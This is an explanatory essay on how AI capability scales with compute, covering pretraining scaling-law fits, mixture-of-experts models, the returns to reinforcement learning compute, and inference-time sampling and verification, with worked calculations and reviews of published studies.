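| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |

The total loss falls by 7% in the first step but by only 2.4% in the last, because by then most of the remaining loss is irreducible. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

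Much of the gap between the exponent of 0.178 and the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported comes from the floor on the loss, which their law lacked. On the corrected Chinchilla curve at 10^20 FLOP, towards the upper end of the 2020 experiments, a 1% increase in compute lowers the total loss by 0.051%, about the same as under Kaplan's law. The slopes differ at higher compute, where the Chinchilla curve flattens towards its floor.

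The same formula shows how a poor split of compute between model size and training data hid part of the return. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, and nearly all of the increase went to a larger model. By the corrected formula, this cut the reducible loss by 7%, while a developer who always split compute optimally would have cut it by 16% with the same proportional increase. These figures are illustrative, since the formula's constants come from DeepMind's data and training recipe. Anyone judging scaling by those two models would have thought it was nearly exhausted, when the gain was small mostly because the models were trained on too little text.

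Following the 2020 rule for long enough would even have changed the slope. If data grows only as C^0.27, the data penalty shrinks as C^(−0.27 × 0.366), or C^(−0.099), and eventually becomes the larger of the two penalties. Each tenfold increase in compute would then remove only about 20% of the reducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that switching from the 2020 split to the Chinchilla split was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 compute budgets, and more at larger ones. This assumes developers had been following the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

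### What can distort the curve

A curve fitted over a short range can be inaccurate beyond it, especially if it lacks a floor, a value below which the predicted loss can't fall. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models and used them to forecast the loss of the three largest, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The curve without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model. Adding a floor cut the average forecast error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6%.

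*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that, even with the right formula, uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the forecast for the reducible loss is off by 2% after one order of magnitude and 7% after three.

Settings that suit one scale can be wrong at another. Porian and colleagues found that shorter warmup and tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but made little difference at larger ones. Skipping them raises the loss of the small models, which makes the fitted curve too steep and overstates the return to compute. Learning-rate decay helps more as budgets grow, so omitting it understates the return. Only their tuned experiment produced losses that followed a power law with a floor and extrapolated well. They tested the extrapolation by training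 a model with 901 million parameters on about three times the compute of the largest fitted runs, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend.

The exponent in that fit was about 0.1, which would mean that tenfold compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss, rather than the third implied by an exponent of 0.178. Some of the difference may be real, because the training data were different. But the floor and the exponent are also hard to separate, because a higher floor with a steeper curve can look much like a lower floor with a shallower one. In the replication of the Chinchilla fit, the standard error on the floor is 0.03, which is about a third of the reducible loss left at 10^25 FLOP.

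The fitting method can also add bias. The U-shaped curves in the IsoFLOP method are not true parabolas, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the real optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens even with noise-free artificial data, unless α and β are equal. The error grows if the experimenter tries a wider range of sizes or centres it badly. On published data for Meta's Llama 3, the method gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full formula did. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the resulting split would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. After Czech and colleagues filtered out the badly placed runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

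The bottom of the U-shaped curve is fairly flat, so the optimal split is hard to locate. This also means a developer can misjudge the best amount of data by more than half and lose only a few per cent of the compute budget.

Many developers deliberately depart from the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore train a smaller model on more text, which is known as overtraining.

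The corrected Chinchilla formula can estimate when training a smaller model on more text saves compute overall. With a training budget of 10^24 FLOP, the best model has 96 billion parameters and a reducible loss of 0.143. Spending the same budget on a model a quarter of that size, with four times the text, gives a reducible loss of 0.160. An optimal run could reach 0.160 with about half the compute, but its model would have 69 billion parameters. The overtrained model has only 24 billion, so it uses about a third as much compute for each token it processes. After about 5 trillion tokens of use, this saving makes up for the extra training compute.

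A chart of released models can make the return to training compute look poor, because some developers accept less efficient training to get models that are cheaper to run. The formula also assumes that all training text is new, which becomes unrealistic once a developer has to repeat data.

### How far the fits extrapolate

The strongest recent test is Delphi, a set of models from Marin, a team that publishes its models and training records. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the final loss before training its largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. All the models follow one recipe, which adjusts the learning rate and other settings by rule as the compute budget grows, so the small runs don't differ from the large one in the ways that misled the 2020 study.

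*Meta Models* (2026) describes the design and compares several ways of fitting the same data. The fits used 81 runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and seven larger runs tested them, the largest at 333 times the top of the fitted range. The Marin team's own forecast missed the seven losses by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 runs missed them by 0.149. The researchers cut the error to 0.009 by correcting the Chinchilla fit with TabPFN, a model built to make predictions from tables of data, but they did this after the results were known.

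A loss forecast can look excellent and still give a poor estimate of compute. On the corrected Chinchilla curve at 10^23 FLOP, an error of 0.149 in loss corresponds to misjudging the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of at least about 19, compared with about 1.6 for an error of 0.018.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show the same problem in four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data. For each set, they fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

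These are extremes found by deliberate search, and part of the spread exists because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But better fitting would not always remove the spread. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible but implied compute requirements that differed by a factor of 75. They also point out that the recommended ratio of data to parameters has held up fairly well. These fits are therefore more reliable for dividing a compute budget between data and parameters than for predicting the gains from a budget 300 times larger. Marin's success suggests that careful design narrows the uncertainty, but it is a single forecast, made by one team for a particular recipe.

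Newer formulas do better than Chinchilla's on some data. Two papers from 2026, *Skaling* and *Practical Scaling Laws*, use Farseer, a public grid of about 400 runs. In *Skaling*, a new formula had an error of 0.47% on models larger than those used to fit it, compared with 1.48% for Chinchilla's. On the runs furthest from the fitted ones, the new formula's error was 2.32% and Chinchilla's was 2.46%. *Practical Scaling Laws* reports a clear improvement over Chinchilla's formula on seven large held-out runs, but these used only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the fitted ones. These results suggest that an improvement over Chinchilla's formula is easier to show close to the fitted data.

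Forecasts of benchmark scores extend over a similar range. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger than those it fitted, with an average error below 3 percentage points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how often models solve problems were useful only if the largest fitted model used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

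None of these tests covers the largest models of 2026. OpenAI has published losses for its base models by date but not by training compute, so nobody outside the company can fit a scaling law to them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that he would still love to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The laws above describe dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks (the experts). Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token, while capacity also depends on the total number. Developers therefore have more to optimise at each compute budget than model size and the amount of data.

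*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent and the University of Macau, fits a law with five factors: the amount of data, the total parameters, the active parameters, the number of active experts, and the proportion of experts that all tokens share. The best values for the last two do not depend on the amount of data, but the best fraction of active parameters shrinks as the model grows. A developer who chose this fraction in small experiments and kept it for larger models would set it too high and underestimate the return, much as people did with the 2020 split.

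An early result suggested that the benefit of adding experts fades as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this result understated the benefit because the experimenters had held the number of training tokens fixed. The theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law but not the exponents. Under those conditions, a mixture of experts needs less compute than a dense model to reach a given loss, but gains no more from each tenfold increase in compute.

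Forecasting loss seems to work for these models too. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (May 2026) reported that Marin had preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The run used 10^23 FLOP, the same as the largest Delphi model, and finished with a lower loss than forecast.

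## How much does extra reinforcement learning compute buy?

Researchers measure the return to reinforcement learning (RL) compute by the share of test problems a model solves, because pretraining loss cannot show what RL adds. They usually score the model at intervals during one long training run and fit a curve to the early scores. The score can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to level off. Much of the dispute about RL is over where it levels off and why.

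### Training on answers that a program can check

Most published measurements come from mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. At each training step, the model attempts each problem in a batch several times. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the average for that problem.

The algorithm learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts get the same mark. With 16 attempts, this happens about 85% of the time if the model's success rate is 1% (all fail) or 99% (all pass), and almost never if it is 50%. Progress on a problem therefore tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the top.

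### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves to experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of use of a single AI chip. They use the same S-curve formula as before, with different letters:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C GPU-hours, R0 is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which R is halfway from R0 to A, and B is the steepness of the curve. The researchers call B the efficiency, though a low C_mid also means faster progress.

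Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 problems kept out of training, 16 times each.

A power law with a ceiling did badly on these data. When the researchers fitted one to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% in both cases, and the run did level off near 65%. The two formulas are nearly the same far beyond the S-curve's midpoint, so the power law failed because it could not fit the earlier part of the run.

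The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second. This was an easier test than it sounds, because under the published constants the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise in score over the second half was therefore at most 3 percentage points. The forecast also held for a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta. There, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted the score up to 45,000, a stretch over which the curve rises by up to 6 points.

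### Choices that move the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also changed the training recipe one part at a time. The most striking improvement came from calculating the model's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities, which makes it sensitive to small errors.

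The loss function, which turns the marks into parameter updates, also changed the ceiling. In DAPO, one popular version, a single setting that limits how strongly each update can favour a token changed it too. Other choices mainly changed the speed. They included how the algorithm averages over long and short attempts, how it rescales the marks, and whether it penalises long answers.

The researchers combined the best options in a recipe called ScaleRL and then varied the scale of training in several ways.

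| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |
| 24 attempts per problem, same total batch | 0.590 | 3,054 | 2.22 |

Three repeats of the standard recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling. The longer answers, larger batch and larger model all raised the ceiling by more than that. The longer answers and larger batch also moved the midpoint to more than four times as many GPU-hours, so they would have looked like mistakes in a short experiment.

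The results don't separate ceiling from speed as cleanly as the list suggests. When the researchers removed one component at a time from ScaleRL, every version of the 8-billion-parameter model kept a ceiling within the error margin of the full recipe's, even without the precision fix. The fix had raised the ceiling by 9 points in a weaker recipe but added almost nothing in ScaleRL, although it helped again on Scout. The study's abstract says that the order of the training problems and the handling of slightly outdated attempts mainly affect speed, but the detailed results attribute a higher ceiling to both.

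### When the early leader loses

Suppose two recipes both start at a score of 0.20 and have B equal to 1. Recipe one has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. Recipe two has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 40,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe one | Recipe two |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| 110,000 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.681 |

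Recipe one leads by 10 points at 10,000 hours, but recipe two catches up at 110,000. At 160,000 hours, recipe two reaches a score of 0.60, which recipe one can never reach. At a million hours, recipe two leads by more than 8 points.

Fitting curves to short tests is an unreliable way to compare recipes' ceilings. Well before the midpoint, the gain is approximately (A − R0) × (C/C_mid)^B, so a recipe with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can look much like one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. For example, a third recipe with a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 15,000 hours would score 0.238 after 1,000 hours, against 0.236 for recipe one, but would be almost 20 points ahead at a million hours.

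Some recipes break down before reaching their fitted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that training often became unstable when 10% to 15% of the attempts hit their length limit before reaching an answer. One widely used recipe broke down this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve does not describe this kind of failure, which can be found only by training for longer.

### S-curve or straight line

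Many RL runs end before any plateau appears, so a straight line in the logarithm of compute may describe their results as well as a curve that levels off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total as in the first 200 steps.

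The straight line and the S-curve were hard to tell apart within the fitted range, where each explained between about 85% and 99% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. Beyond that range, the forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the five-benchmark average, but less reliable for coding and planning, where scores moved erratically. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects began to level off, as the S-curve predicted.

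Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the fitted ceilings as long-run limits, and their own results support the warning. For the mathematics-only model on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the fit put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the compute used. For the other model on the same benchmark, fitting the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps.

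In the straight-line fits for AIME 2024, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the mathematics-only model gained 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the model that also trained on coding gained 22. The return to RL compute therefore depended heavily on the training problems, even with the same starting model and algorithm.

Cheng's team also derived both formulas from a simplified model of RL, in which training mainly changes how often an AI uses a strategy that works. Both formulas closely match the simplified model over a limited range of improvement, which helps explain why the two fits looked so alike.

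### The starting model

Pretraining affects both the level and the slope of the RL curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles with known solutions. A model got credit only if it found every move in the solution.

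Most of these runs were too short to show where performance would level off, so the researchers fitted straight lines. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and this correlation grew stronger as RL compute increased. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, but they tested only that size.

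The best split of compute between pretraining and RL depended on the total budget. A small budget was best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because RL did little to improve a weak starting model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A formula fitted to all the runs put RL's best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million.

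These results are for tiny models on a narrow task, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. They do show that RL and pretraining are partly complementary, since improving the pretrained model also raises the return to the next unit of RL compute. Comparisons that treat the two only as rival uses of chips leave out this effect.

### Ord on information per unit of compute

Toby Ord made the best-known case that RL uses compute poorly. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he argues that RL gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does.

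In pretraining, a model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Ord estimates that this supplies up to 16 bits of information per token early on and about 3 bits for most of training. In RL, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a mark of right or wrong. That mark carries at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and about half a bit when the success rate is 10%. RL on long reasoning therefore supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and for tasks that require a million tokens, it supplies less than one millionth of a bit per token.

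Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from either source, and it may learn much less. Graders can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Some information is also more useful, such as whether a program works compared with the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. He suggests that RL may still produce great depth in the skills it trains, but without the breadth that came with pretraining.

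Low information per token also can't explain a shallow curve by itself. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for every gain, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic axis but have the same slope. For the slope to be lower too, the information gained per unit of compute would have to fall faster during RL than during pretraining. That could happen if the marks became more predictable as accuracy rose, if the model overfitted its training problems, or if its answers grew longer. Longer answers increase the compute needed for each training step. If answer length grew in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow as the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, and a score that rises with the logarithm of steps would gain half as much from each tenfold increase in compute as it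 would if answer length stayed constant.

The effect was smaller in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Together, their fits for steps and for GPU-hours imply that compute grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.4, which would cut the slope by a little under 30%.

The chess experiments are also hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Ord's argument. If a unit of RL compute improved a model only a tiny fraction as much as a unit of pretraining compute, the best split would give RL almost no compute even at large budgets, yet RL's share rose to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. However, the chess models wrote short answers to short puzzles, so each graded answer took far less compute than on the long tasks Ord had in mind.

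### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Ord also tried to measure the slope directly in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published charts of how its early reasoning models' AIME scores rose with RL compute. For o1, a hundredfold increase in compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering both o1 and its successor o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase. Both amount to roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase, close to the 13 and 22 points in Cheng's much smaller experiments.

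Letting o1 reason for longer raised its score at about twice the slope of extra RL training. Going from a score of 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute, and at the RL slope it would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord then used earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. On those estimates, matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

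While RL made up only a small part of training compute, scaling it up improved models without adding much to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord cited a chart from xAI suggesting that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, and he thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute before RL could no longer improve models with relatively little extra compute.

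Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for these slopes is thin. The charts contain few points, outsiders don't know the training details, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. It also pointed out that in the study by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older, widely used algorithm.

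If each tenfold increase in compute added 32 points instead of 16, a 60-point gain would take fewer than two tenfold increases instead of almost four, so the required increase in compute would fall from several thousandfold to less than a hundredfold. The comparison between ScaleRL and GRPO comes from much smaller runs than OpenAI's, so it doesn't show that frontier developers achieved the same improvement. But it does show that Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100 describes particular recipes on particular tests and could change quickly.

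Epoch AI agreed with Ord that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money each time someone uses the model. It added that RL enables models to do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of reasoning. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference compute does not apply to those tasks.

Ord's arithmetic about the low starting point is more robust than his slopes. Whatever the slope, a developer can raise RL from 1% of its training compute to half only once. After that, RL has to compete with pretraining for new chips on equal terms. Whether it still deserves them depends on the recipe. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady, log-linear gains in training scores from more RL steps for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, so at least one large developer had not yet seen its curve bend. (Meta's result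 is for steps, and would look less favourable against compute if the answers grew longer.)

### The ceiling of a recipe and the ceiling of RL

A fitted ceiling is specific to one recipe, starting model, set of training problems and test. RL can do at least as well as its best recipe, so any fitted ceiling that proves accurate is a lower bound on what RL can reach. On the mathematics problems used by Khatri and colleagues, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with a numerical correction, to 0.645 with longer answers or larger batches, and to 0.71 with a larger model. The larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

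How far RL can improve a model depends on the starting model, even when its size stays the same. Shen and colleagues found that a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher RL ceiling for their 20-million-parameter chess model, the only one with long enough runs to fit an S-curve. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the ceiling as a function of the compute spent on supervised fine-tuning, a stage before RL in which the model imitates worked solutions. A developer may therefore be able to get past an RL plateau by returning to an earlier stage of training.

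*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds training data and the quality of the checker to the factors that can move the ceiling. It treats the design of the loss function as affecting speed rather than the ceiling, whereas Khatri's team found that it moved the ceiling in their weaker recipe. Both may be right, since the effect largely disappeared once the rest of the recipe was good. If developers run short of suitable problems, using more compute on the same ones may not make up for the shortage.

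The choice of test can also create or hide a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues scored their models mainly on problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, those scores kept rising after results on separate benchmarks had stalled, so whether RL appeared to be still absorbing compute depended on which scores were used. Errors in a test's answer key can also cap scores. If 5% of the answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score about 95%.

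A ceiling for the whole paradigm would be more plausible if RL could only increase how often a model produces solutions it could already generate. Researchers test for this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL, and counting the problems it solves at least once. If RL raises the success rate of single attempts but not this count, it has made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve more problems.

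The results are mixed. With 1,024 attempts per problem, Cheng's mathematics-trained Qwen model solved 25 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, against 27 for the model before RL. The original model had solved one of the two extra problems only three times and the other only once, so the difference could easily be chance. On BoxNet, a planning task, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51% after RL. On easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

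In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL can produce the gains on BoxNet just by making rare but valid strategies more common, so even those gains don't prove that RL taught the model new strategies. But a strategy that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is useless to almost anyone. If RL makes it work one time in ten, it has added a usable ability, whether or not the strategy was new.

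## How much does extra compute at the time of use buy?

Developers can spend extra inference compute on a task in two ways. The model can write one longer chain of reasoning, trying ideas and correcting mistakes, or it can make many separate attempts, from which a person or a program picks one. Researchers show the gain from either method by plotting score against tokens, dollars or attempts, usually on a logarithmic scale.

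For a long chain, evaluators can run the model separately at each budget, or run it once with a large budget and record when it first gets the task right. In a note on capability metrics, METR (2026) points out that the two methods are comparable only if the model's early work doesn't depend on the budget it is given. It might, just as a person given a week for a job may start it differently from someone given a day.

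### At least one success in k attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with a hundred and 95% with three hundred. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but 37% of batches that size contain none, while some contain two or three.

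If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs $1 and works 1% of the time, a solution costs about $100, which is still less than paying a person $500 for the job. This assumes that recognising a success costs nothing.

### Why the average climbs more slowly

On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every further hundred attempts multiply the chance of failure by 0.37. The average failure rate over a benchmark falls more slowly, because the first attempts solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones. The table shows a hypothetical benchmark with four equal-sized groups of problems.

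| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points to the average. The average therefore follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, although no single problem does. The line ends soon after 10,000 attempts because the test has no harder problems.

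Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the average follows a power law. If the values of p lie evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth of the failures. If more of the problems crowd near p = 0, failures fall more slowly. In general, the failure rate falls as k^(−b) when the density of problems near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). With b at 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts still leaves half the failures. (Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once a model solves most problems.)

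The researchers found this pattern in small models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems, where each problem followed the exponential and the average followed a power law. The return to extra attempts therefore depends on the test's mix of problems as well as the model, and repeated attempts will look more useful on a benchmark without very hard problems.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

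Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, distinguished coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right attempt. When a program can check the answers, an increase in coverage means more problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Without tests to identify the correct fixes, the gain from extra attempts would have been smaller.

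Mathematics problems without a checker gave a very different result. As attempts by a small Llama 3 model rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then chose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a second model that rates them. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem, and the selection methods missed more than half of them. (Some of the coverage may be luck, since a faulty argument can end in the right number.)

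Voting stops helping because more votes only identify the model's most common answer more reliably, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but as the number of votes grows, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to win. Across a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that such a limit exists and depends only on the model's distribution of answers. Weighting the votes with a reward model that favours right answers on average raises the limit but does not remove it.

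An unreliable checker also limits the gain from extra attempts. Suppose p is 1% and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts it accepts about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time, however many attempts the model makes. If p is 0.01%, only about 1% of accepted answers are right. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers as well as more attempts.

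Difficulty also affects how best to spend the compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared using a verifier to search for a good solution with letting the model adapt its answers, and found that the better method varied with the problem. Choosing the method to suit each problem was more than four times as efficient as "best-of-N", in which a verifier picks the highest-rated of N attempts. With equal total FLOP, a small model could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had some success.

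### Longer runs on current benchmarks

Reasoning models can now work on one task for millions of tokens, running code and revising their answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what longer runs add by giving six OpenAI and Anthropic models larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Most of the team was at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models could submit repeatedly, and on most benchmarks a run succeeded if any submission was right. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget.

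| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 63% | 65% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 66% | 72% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 42% | 61% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 67% | 70% |
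| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% | 78% |

TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget limit. Its total gain looks negligible only because its usual budget was already close to the tested one. HealthBench scores stayed flat over an almost thousandfold increase. These results are averages over models that differed widely, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath.

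Ten runs beat one on every benchmark, with the largest gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. But a success in any of the ten counts, so the comparison measures whether at least one run succeeds. A doctor given ten different answers would still have to choose one. Recognizing the right answer also mattered within single runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when the evaluators told it whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not.

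Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. Three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, although the sample had only 12 problems. Splitting can still save time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long chain used fewer tokens than majority voting, but parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

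AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why many curves keep rising smoothly. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour's work took millions of tokens, and a week's work took billions, so each increase in budget lets agents complete longer tasks. Repeated sampling works differently, because extra compute gives the model more chances to succeed rather than meeting a minimum budget for the task.

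AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased their length from about 2 hours to 14. If tokens had been the only constraint, twenty times the budget should have allowed tasks at least twenty times longer, so the models' abilities must have been a constraint too.

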